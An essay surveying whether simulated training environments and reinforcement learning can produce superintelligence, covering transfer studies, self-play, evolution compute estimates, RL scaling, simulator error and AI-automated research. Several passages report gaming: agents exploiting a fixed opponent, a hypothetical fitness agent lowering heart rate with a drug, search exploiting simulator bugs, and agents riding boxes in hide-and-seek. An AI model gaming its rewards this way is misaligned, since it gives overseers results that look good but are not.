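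Agents that use tools may have more to gain, because what they find in one step can make the next step possible. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching. On questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first, the number it could solve within 64 attempts rose slightly, from 77 to 81 out of 100. *KARL* (2026) reports a much bigger improvement, with a trained search agent doing better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. But in other studies the base model often caught up only after hundreds of attempts, so sixteen is too few to show that it wouldn't catch up here.

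### From simple games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The models saw no mathematics or science problems in training. Still, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same base model reached 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well, because the model found ways to exploit that opponent and then stopped improving.

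The researchers looked for reasoning habits that could have carried over from games to maths. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, where they are less often useful. These figures depend on how another language model classified the reasoning.

A model that had already been trained to reason gained far less, rising from 60.4% to 61.8%. This suggests that the first model mostly learned from the games to think a problem through before answering, which ordinary reasoning training also teaches. If so, training on more games wouldn't keep raising scores by ten points.

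### From simulated physics to exam questions

A physics simulator can teach a model the more specific skill of solving physics problems. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that assembles random scenes from parts such as pulleys, blocks and springs. The simulator, MuJoCo, calculates what happens, and the program turns the result into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

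After about 6,400 such questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters improved on every exam:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| International Physics Olympiad, mechanics | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| PHYSICS (textbook problems) | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.4% | 44.5% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 78.4% | 82.8% |

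The largest gain by far was on JEEBench, whose mechanics questions closely match what the simulator covers. The Olympiad set has only 77 questions, so the gain there amounts to about four more correct answers. But smaller and newer models improved on it by similar amounts, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Simulated questions also compared well with human-written ones as training material. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on the Olympiad questions rose from 5.7% to 13.2% after training on simulated physics, and to 10.0% after training on a well-known set of 17,000 maths problems. Part of that advantage comes from practising physics rather than maths. A fairer comparison is between two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter base model. The one trained on over 5,000 human-written physics problems scored 38.6%, and the one trained on simulated questions scored 40.0%, a difference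 of one question.

Question quality mattered a great deal. Some questions could be answered correctly by ignoring part of the scene, for instance by treating two moving blocks as one. To find these, the researchers removed parts of the scene and reran the simulation, then discarded any question whose answer stayed the same. Without this filter, the 3-billion-parameter model reached only 7.1%. The training method mattered too. Imitating stronger models' solutions, which had widened ability in Yue and colleagues' tests, lowered the larger model's Olympiad score to 15.9%.

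### Between unlike environments

Mechanics questions from a simulator and from an exam still have a lot in common. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and measured their performance in others. Performance improved in most of the other environments, but far less than in the training environment. Transfer worked between a simulated shop and a question-answering task, probably because both involve searching.

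*State2State* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on human-written tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, helped little in ALFWorld, a text-based household. The same amount of training helped more when the goals came from exploring the laboratory. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents learn more transferable skills in environments that show them a lot of information and require complex planning. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent sees also improved transfer.

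Training on one task sometimes fails to improve performance on others, or makes it worse. After Zhai and colleagues trained a model on search, it still solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems, the same as before. SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics and science when it learned to play games. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, finds strong transfer among mathematics, code and science but hardly any benefit for abstract logic. It also warns that training on very hard problems can make a model worse at similar but easier ones.

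The survey attributes the strong transfer to the amount of mathematics, code and science in the text that models are first trained on. An experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue supports this. They described the same arithmetic in two settings, one of which was rare in the model's initial training. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to the rare setting when that setting made up 1% of the initial training, even for the longest problems, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

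Models also have difficulty combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills often couldn't use them together, and that they solved almost no problems requiring a new strategy. Practice at combining skills helps models use them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training. Sun and colleagues likewise found that skills transferred well to harder and recombined tasks, but poorly to tasks that called for a different approach.

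### How much breadth matters

Current models have uneven abilities. Gemini models that could answer expert science questions failed at nearly all of SIMA 2's game tasks before they trained on games. This would make sense if each environment mainly improves the skills it exercises. Developers also buy copies of apps like Slack for training, which they would have less reason to do if their models could learn office software from coding tasks. But uneven abilities don't prove that environments are the cause, because models have also read much more about some subjects than others, and some skills are easier to check and therefore to reward.

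The SPIRAL experiment included a small, direct test of whether training on more games helps. Training on the poker game alone brought the average score to 43.4%, and adding the other two games raised it by only 1.1 points. Variety helped more with playing games. The model trained on all three won 59.5% of its matches against a Gemini model, compared with 52.9% for the best single-game specialist. A wider range of environments therefore seems to help mainly by covering more kinds of task, while training in just one environment can produce a general habit of careful reasoning.

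Results from three games are weak evidence of what training in thousands of environments would do. To find out, researchers could train identical models on ten, a hundred and a thousand kinds of environment, using the same total computing power, and test them on tasks unlike any in the training. If each new kind of environment improved performance on unfamiliar tasks as much as the last, developers could hope to cover most human work without simulating all of it. If the gains shrank, they would have to build an environment for nearly every skill they wanted. None of these studies included that experiment, and most used models far smaller than the leading ones.

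## Why do some researchers expect simulation to lead to superintelligence?

Researchers who expect training in simulation to lead to superintelligence mostly extrapolate from the success of self-play in games or argue by analogy with evolution. No experiment has yet shown that practice in more and more environments produces general ability.

### An opponent that is always good enough

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, emailed colleagues and Elon Musk a research update with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". OpenAI (2024) later published the email in answer to Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever's argument has this form:

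1. Agents of similar ability always find one another challenging, however able they are. This is true of a group of children and would be true of a group of superintelligences.
2. An agent can only meet the challenge by outsmarting the others.
3. A game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so there is a great deal to learn.
4. Agents in self-play will therefore become more and more intelligent, "without bound".

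AlphaZero supports the first premise, although KataGo's games against itself never exposed the mistakes that both sides shared. The third premise doesn't justify "without bound", because two perfect players of noughts and crosses have nothing left to learn, and Go has a limit too, though a very distant one. Even with a richer game, the second premise would still be a problem. Outsmarting an opponent at Go takes skill at Go, so the pressure to win produces general intelligence only if the game rewards nearly every kind of thinking. Children learn to think in so many ways from the world they grow up in as well as from each other.

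In July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody yet knew how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, or adapt to unfamiliar situations. He still expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting in a "competitive multiagent simulation", which by his timetable could have happened between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and mentioned that people could beat OpenAI's Dota program by "playing weirdly".

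By November 2025 Sutskever had changed his mind about self-play. He told Patel in an interview that it had attracted him because it needed computing power and no data, but that competition between agents, as researchers had practised it, was "too narrow" because it taught only negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought the idea survived in related methods, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work. He also suggested using competition to encourage variety, since agents that can see one another's approaches to a problem have a reason to try something else.

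### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton make a broader argument, in which the agent doesn't need an opponent:

1. Imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people know, and developers will soon have used up the best human data.
2. An agent's own experience provides new data, which improves as the agent does. A fixed method of generating artificial data would soon fall behind.
3. Reinforcement learning has already turned such data into superhuman play in games, and agents can now act on computers and, through them, in the world.
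4. The world offers measurable rewards for almost any goal.
5. Agents that learn from experience will therefore surpass people in many fields.

The limit is less sharp than the first premise implies, since OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem largely by combining tools people had already developed.

The fourth premise needs the most defence, because a measurement is rarely the same as a goal. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. But an agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate could score well by recommending a drug that slows the heart. To address this, Silver and Sutton suggest that users report whether they are satisfied, so that the network can gradually adjust the reward. They admit that this doesn't guarantee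 success. It also works only if the user notices that something is wrong, so it still depends partly on the human judgment they wanted to avoid.

Silver and Sutton's conclusion is about experience in general, and most of the experience they have in mind is real. They give simulators a smaller role, such as estimating the strength of a new material. Agents would also plan using world models, which they would correct against real observations. Real experience is slow to gather, as in a drug trial, and Silver and Sutton think such delays could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. A simulator can remove the delay, as GIGAFLOW did for driving, but only for things it models correctly.

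### Evolution as a precedent

Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm", a process that would invent its own neural networks, learning methods and training environments. Clune, who also helped create POET, was writing about general AI at or above human level. The argument is:

1. In machine learning, learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. Programmers used to write the edge detectors in vision systems, for example, and since about 2012 networks have learned their own.
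2. Evolution is a simple process that wasn't aiming at intelligence, yet it produced the human mind. So at least one algorithm can generate general intelligence.
3. Researchers can find a process that keeps what made evolution work but needs far less computing.
4. Such a process could therefore produce general AI, probably sooner than people who design and assemble every part by hand.

Clune was very unsure about the word "probably", and considered creating environments automatically the hardest part. Rewarding intelligence directly doesn't help when every candidate fails, just as IQ tests wouldn't help select among bacteria, because they would all score zero. A reward can also favor the wrong work. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and nobody would have invented it by rewarding engineers for slightly faster ovens. Clune therefore wanted a system that produces an ever wider range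 of environments and of agents that can live in them, much as gazelles made room for cheetahs. Hughes and colleagues later argued similarly that superhuman AI has to be open-ended.

In an early experiment, Clune and colleagues trained one network to generate practice images for another. The second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast as it did from real examples, although the generated images looked meaningless to people. But the researchers knew in advance what they wanted the second network to learn, and Clune did not know what to reward when there is no such target. Newer systems such as OMNI use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, so they rely on the human writing that model was trained on.

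Developments since 2019 only partly support the first premise. Learned systems have continued to outperform hand-designed ones, but the most capable were trained first on human text and use network architectures designed by people.

The second premise has a subtler weakness, which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, anyone able to make the argument would live on such a planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how often it does. Crows and octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, also became clever, which suggests that much of the route to intelligence didn't depend on luck. That evidence doesn't cover the last step to human intelligence, which happened once. Evolution also hasn't produced anything that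 outperforms large groups of human experts, so it provides no precedent for superintelligence.

### Companies acting on these views

Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's London start-up, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn reports was Europe's largest seed investment (a company's first major funding round). Three of its new "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. In June the company agreed to use Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described it then as having "grand ambitions and no product". The company says it plans to build superintelligence, and the best public evidence for that plan is still its researchers' work at DeepMind.

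*Our Path to Superintelligence* (Cameron, 2026), published by the world-model company Odyssey, argues that a fixed environment limits the intelligence of whatever learns in it, just as a civilisation that could only ever use fire for energy would be limited in what it could discover. If a neural network generates the environment, the environment and the agents can improve together and keep challenging each other.

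Cameron describes three projects. Agora-1 is a world model that several people or agents can share. In PROWL-1, an agent searches video games for situations that a world model predicts badly, and the model then trains on those failures. In the third, five agents learned to move and attack as a team in StarCraft II.

None of these shows agents becoming generally more capable because their world was learned. The StarCraft agents practised in the ordinary game. The evidence from PROWL-1 is that the agent improved the world model, and that process ends once the model predicts the game perfectly, because the agent has no failures left to find. Cameron says he believes that larger systems, with many agents and people in generated and physical worlds, could go far beyond language models, but this is a hope for future systems rather than a result.

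### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues take a more cautious approach. They assume that somebody has already built AGI, and describe four ways in which AI might then become superintelligent. The routes can run in parallel and speed one another up:

| Route | Where simulation or interaction comes in | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More computing, data and larger models | Simulated practice supplements scarce human data | How much ability each increase in scale brings |
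| New kinds of algorithm | Possibly reinforcement learning from the start, or explicit world models | New ideas are almost impossible to predict |
| Groups of agents | Agents divide up work, perhaps by trading in virtual economies | Nobody understands well how abilities emerge in groups |
| AI that improves AI | Automatic curricula and learned world models are early examples | Progress could explode, fade quickly or do anything in between |

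On the first route, Genewein and colleagues think simulation could mean that the shortage of human data only slows progress instead of stopping it. Where a good simulator exists, more computing power produces more data, and they cite DeepMind's AdA as a successful example.

The third route relies on agents working together, whether or not they were trained together. Millions of copies of a human-level system, all running much faster than people, might together be a superintelligence even if no single copy was. But Sutskever told Patel he wasn't sure how much copies of himself would add, since a team benefits from people who think differently. Genewein and colleagues similarly report that today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

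AI that improves AI needs tests of general ability that still work when the system is better than its testers, and nobody knows how to build them. Genewein and colleagues point out that systems training repeatedly on their own output often stop improving or get worse, as R-Zero's model did. They conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", a much weaker claim than Sutskever's "without bound". They also start by assuming AGI exists, so they don't argue that simulation would produce it.

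### What repeating evolution would cost

Clune wrote that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation". Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put a number on it in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated how much computing all the nervous systems in the history of animals had done. In her calculation, about $10^{21}$ animals are alive at any time, and a typical one is a tiny worm whose nervous system does the equivalent of $10^4$ arithmetic operations a second. The period since the first neurons is about a billion years, on the order of $10^{16}$ seconds:

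$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

AI companies rarely publish how many operations they use to train their largest models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, one of the highest public estimates. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times that. Today's largest training runs are probably several times bigger than Grok 4's, but that hardly changes the comparison.

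Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take 24 years, but the growth couldn't continue that long with anything like today's hardware. A good AI chip does very roughly $10^{12}$ operations per joule, so $10^{41}$ operations would take about a billion years of the world's current electricity production.

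Better algorithms also help. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective" computing. If that rate lasted, the gap would close in about 14 years.

Cotra's figure could be too low for this purpose, because it covers only the animals' nervous systems. A simulation would also have to compute the world they lived in. But there are better reasons to think that a deliberate effort could cost far less:

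- Evolution wasn't trying to produce intelligence, and most of the computing went on in animals that contributed nothing to it.
- Genes record little beyond which animals left offspring, so most of what an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it. A training program can adjust every weight in a network after each batch of attempts and copy the result exactly.
- A simulator can leave out whatever doesn't matter to the skill in question. AlphaZero needed the rules of chess but not the physics of wood.

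These savings multiply. If training needed only a millionth of the animals and learned a thousand times as efficiently, the total would fall to $10^{32}$ operations, or 200,000 times Grok 4's. Those two factors are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Cotra gave the evolution estimate just a tenth of the weight in her forecast. At the other extreme, she considered the computation one human brain performs while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations, which is less than AI companies already use. But a baby starts with a brain already shaped by evolution. The evolution and brain estimates differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, too wide a range to settle whether the project is affordable.

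In practice, developers have saved the most computing power by starting with human text. This means they don't have to repeat evolution, but they need the text as well as computing power. How much computing power they need then depends on how much ability further reinforcement learning adds.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to find out. They trained language models on about 52,000 maths problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct answers, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve as the computing, $C$, increased:

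$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing needed to get halfway there, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 5,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 2:

| GPU-hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
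| Score | 45.0% | 54.0% | 58.2% | 59.5% |

The last doubling costs four times as much as the first and adds about a seventh as many points.

In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the next 50,000. They also found ways to raise the ceiling. In one experiment, doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

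The results from Khatri and colleagues count against the idea of reaching superintelligence by training one model on one set of problems for longer. They are less relevant to the systems that Sutskever and Clune had in mind, which would keep producing harder tasks. A percentage score on fixed problems has to level off because it can't pass 100%. Khatri and colleagues leave open how well their results would extend to agents that take many steps, and they didn't try to fully measure how the skill carries over to other kinds of problem.

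*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both fit the data well, because most training runs stop long before the curve flattens. In mathematics, predictions were very reliable for up to twice as much computing power, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Neither rule is therefore much use for predicting what would happen with a million times as much.

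The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, based on the benchmark scores of OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it reason for longer. Ord calculated that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically brings the same gain as 100 times as much reasoning. He thought such increases in training had been practical only because developers started from a very low base, and that further ones would soon be impractical.

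Developers can greatly increase reinforcement learning with little extra computing only while it is a small part of training. If it takes 1% of a model's training computing, using ten times as much raises the total by 9%. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used less than 4% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for its initial training, according to Khatri and colleagues. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues report, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, had begun to cost as much as the initial stage or more. The leading developers have therefore largely used up the increases that needed little extra computing. Progress has continued since Ord first published his analysis, including the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, but the companies haven't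 disclosed how much extra reinforcement learning those results took.

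## Can a simulator teach what its makers do not know?

More computing power helps an agent only while it can still learn something true from its environment. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so a program can find those moves by computing. No one has written down the rules of a cell, a market or a war. Anyone who builds a simulator of these has to guess at the missing rules, and an agent trained in it may become superhuman at following rules that don't hold in the real world.

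### The case against simulation

The journalist Timothy Lee makes this objection in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He thinks people who expect superintelligence have drawn the wrong conclusion from chess, where programs overtook people and kept improving. He argues that an accurate simulation of the real world takes a lot of real-world data, so simulation can't replace gathering it. The racing drone Swift fits this account, because its builders had calibrated its simulator with data from flights on the track where it raced. A reader disagreed, replying on the site that a superintelligence could run more accurate simulations than human engineers do, but accepted that it would still need outside data. They still disagreed about how big that improvement would be.

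Physicists have good equations for how atoms move, but using them to simulate a whole human cell is impractical. A cell contains about $10^{14}$ atoms, and standard simulations advance about two millionths of a billionth of a second at a time. Simulating one second would therefore take $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps, or $5 \times 10^{28}$ single-atom updates. That is a hundred times the estimated number of operations in Grok 4's training, and each update takes many operations. The simulation would also have to start with every molecule in the right place, which nobody can measure. Biologists therefore use simplified models and need experiments to find out where those models are wrong.

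Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the objection to most human work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues as follows:

1. AI systems become good at the things they can practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it, but doesn't record anyone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work.
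3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't supply the missing practice, because an AI system that has no contact with the real task can't tell whether it is getting better at it.
5. AI will therefore become superintelligent in most fields only after companies have put it to work throughout the economy.

Reed supports the fourth step with an example from software, where work is unusually easy to check. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. A test of the ability to become president of the United States would be far less reliable, and a lab that trained its models to pass it would learn little about winning elections.

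He adds a more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a company wants to know whether people would pay $30 a month for a new service. Most people have never thought about it, and their decisions will depend on what their friends do and what rivals charge. The company can't find the answer by collecting data beforehand, because the answer doesn't exist until the company starts selling.

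The Diplomacy experiments support Reed, since practice against itself didn't prepare DORA for players with different habits. Reed's own example is weaker. He plans for weeks before playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and his plans fail within minutes. But the game has written rules, so a program could practise it millions of times, which Reed can't. The program would still have to learn how human players choose their allies.

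### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton reaches a similar conclusion, although he is one of the best-known advocates of learning from experience. He and his former student Khurram Javed base their view on what they call the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* states that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't store the best policy for such a world, so it has to approximate. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they apply the same reasoning to simulators, which are also far simpler than the world, and conclude that an agent must keep updating what it has learned.

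In August 2026, Sutton called the industry's use of artificial data "a big mistake". The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* quotes him saying that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds" and that any simulation of the world is "microscopic". He also objects that a person has to decide what data to generate, which limits the agent to what that person thought of. So he wants agents to learn by acting in the real world rather than in a simulator.

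A simulator only has to include the details that affect the task. GIGAFLOW represents cars as moving boxes and leaves out almost everything else about a street, yet the drivers trained in it did well on scenes from real roads. People have driven cars for over a century and know most of the details that matter, but the makers of a new kind of drug often learn which details matter only when the drug fails.

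The hypothesis can even be a reason to build simulators. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) call for simulated worlds much bigger than the agent, so that researchers can study how a small agent should keep learning. An agent might acquire good learning habits there even if none of the facts it learned were true of the real world.

### Facts and their consequences

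The objections combine a theorem, that a simulation can't add facts about the world to those its makers built in, with the false claim that it can't teach anybody anything new.

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let $M$ be some unknown mechanism in the world, $D$ the data and background knowledge that went into a simulator, and $Y$ whatever comes out of it, such as a trained agent. Then

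$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the consequence that no fixed computation can create information about an outside mechanism from nothing.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by acting on either protein A or protein B, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. Researchers could simulate a million patients under each explanation and learn its consequences in detail, but the odds would still be 50:50. A single real experiment that distinguishes the two explanations would settle the question. Simulations can help researchers choose that experiment, for example by showing that the explanations predict different results in patients with kidney disease.

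The inequality ignores how hard the information is to extract. For someone with unlimited computing power, the rules of Go already contain perfect play, so by this measure AlphaZero learned nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rejects this conclusion for anyone with limited computing power, arguing that computation can create information they can use. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Nothing in the rules describes moving objects, but shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and an observer who can't compute every square makes better predictions by learning how gliders behave.

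A simulator can teach its makers things they don't know, as long as those things follow from what they do know. This covers a lot, including the mathematical results of 2026 and any engineering problem whose physics people already understand. It doesn't cover the behaviour of a protein nobody has studied or the plans of a foreign government, which superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it would also have to deal with.

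### Searching with a flawed simulator

Most simulators are partly accurate, and an agent searches them for the design with the highest score. That design is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

Suppose the agent designs batteries. Call a battery's true quality $V$ and the simulator's error $X$, so that the score is $U = V + X$. An average design has a true quality of 0, and both quality and error follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent of quality and average out to zero, the expected true quality of a design with score $u$ is

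$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

which is a simplified form of the equation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Here both variances are 1, so the fraction is one half. A battery that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2, and the rest of its apparent advantage is error.

Searching more still helps. The best of 100 designs has an average true quality of 1.8, and the best of a million has 3.4. But because of the simulator's flaws, the agent has to try about 3,000 designs to reach an average of 2.5, which it would reach with 100 in a perfect simulator.

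The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Say that one design in 100 has an error above 10, one in 10,000 an error above 100, and one in a million an error above 1,000. True quality hardly ever exceeds 5, so the design with the highest score is nearly always the one with the largest error:

| Designs tried | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
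|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score, normal errors | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Winner's true quality, normal errors | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed errors | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a longer search produces a worse battery. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. If the tails of the errors are light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of designs above a cut-off score grows without bound as the cut-off rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, the average falls back to the quality of an ordinary design.

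Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score text for training and found their scores consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about physics simulators, where a bug can produce an enormous error. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, for example, a flaw let agents ride on boxes.

Independence is also doubtful. A simulator fitted to known batteries is least reliable for batteries unlike them, and a search for something new will favour those. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an experiment in which one model stood in for human judgment and a second, imperfect model supplied the reward. As training continued, the true score rose and then fell. The formula above can't produce such a fall, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that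 researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

### Adding real data

The most direct reply to the critics is to check simulated results against reality and correct the simulator. Suppose the agent tries 10,000 battery designs in the simulator, whose errors are normally distributed, and engineers then build the ten with the highest scores and keep the best. The true quality of that design averages about 3.5, compared with 2.7 for the design with the highest simulated score. Ten real tests therefore improve the result about as much as simulating a hundred times as many designs.

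If the errors are heavy-tailed, the ten highest-scoring designs are little better than ten chosen at random, and the best of them averages about 1.5. But when the engineers test these designs, they see that batteries with huge scores perform like ordinary ones, so they can fix the simulator and search again. Swift's builders did this on a small scale, and it works as long as real tests are cheap and quick enough to repeat.

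Some companies want to extend the approach to people. According to Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, the start-up Simile hopes its simulations of society could one day model bank runs and cooperation on climate change. Those simulations would be hard to correct, because bank runs are rare and nobody can cause one as a test.

A second reply is to let agents learn while they work. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Reed also expects progress to come from deployment. He suggests that AI companies might take over whole lines of business to get the data, and that organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

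But learning on the job is slow. If the result of a business decision takes a month to appear, a thousand companies working in parallel would need 83 years to collect a million results. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, so agents learning on the job would have to learn far more from each attempt than it did from each game. Some of their mistakes would also hurt people. *The Eon of Simulation* argues that putting a self-modifying system straight into the real world is not an easy way around the difficulties of simulation.

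### Mastering AI research first

Another reply is that although most of the world is hard to simulate, training could start with software and AI research, because software and many AI experiments run inside a computer. Agents could become superhuman at both through practice, then invent learning methods that need very little data, and use those methods to master biology, business and everything else from the few real examples available.

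Clune, whose start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised more than $650 million, is working on AI that improves itself. He sees about a 10% chance of achieving it within two years and a 50% chance within five, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

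Measurements from November 2026 show rapid progress on the first part of this route. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The comparison over time is approximate because researchers may be giving the agents different tasks as the agents' abilities change. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

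METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

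The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That is a serious weakness in AI that would have to judge its own successors.

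METR has also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

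Reed published his essay in May, before these measurements, but his answer still applies. He expects AI to automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence will quickly follow. An isolated lab would improve its models against its own tests, so its scores would rise whether or not the models got better at anything outside the lab. The doubling at Anthropic depends partly on such scores, because it is based on an index that combines benchmark results.

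He responds similarly to the idea of a new learning method. To find out which of two methods learns unfamiliar work faster, researchers need a varied set of real problems to test them on, and a sealed data centre doesn't have one. DeepMind's AdA, for example, adapted quickly to most new tasks in XLand but failed at a kind that was rare there.

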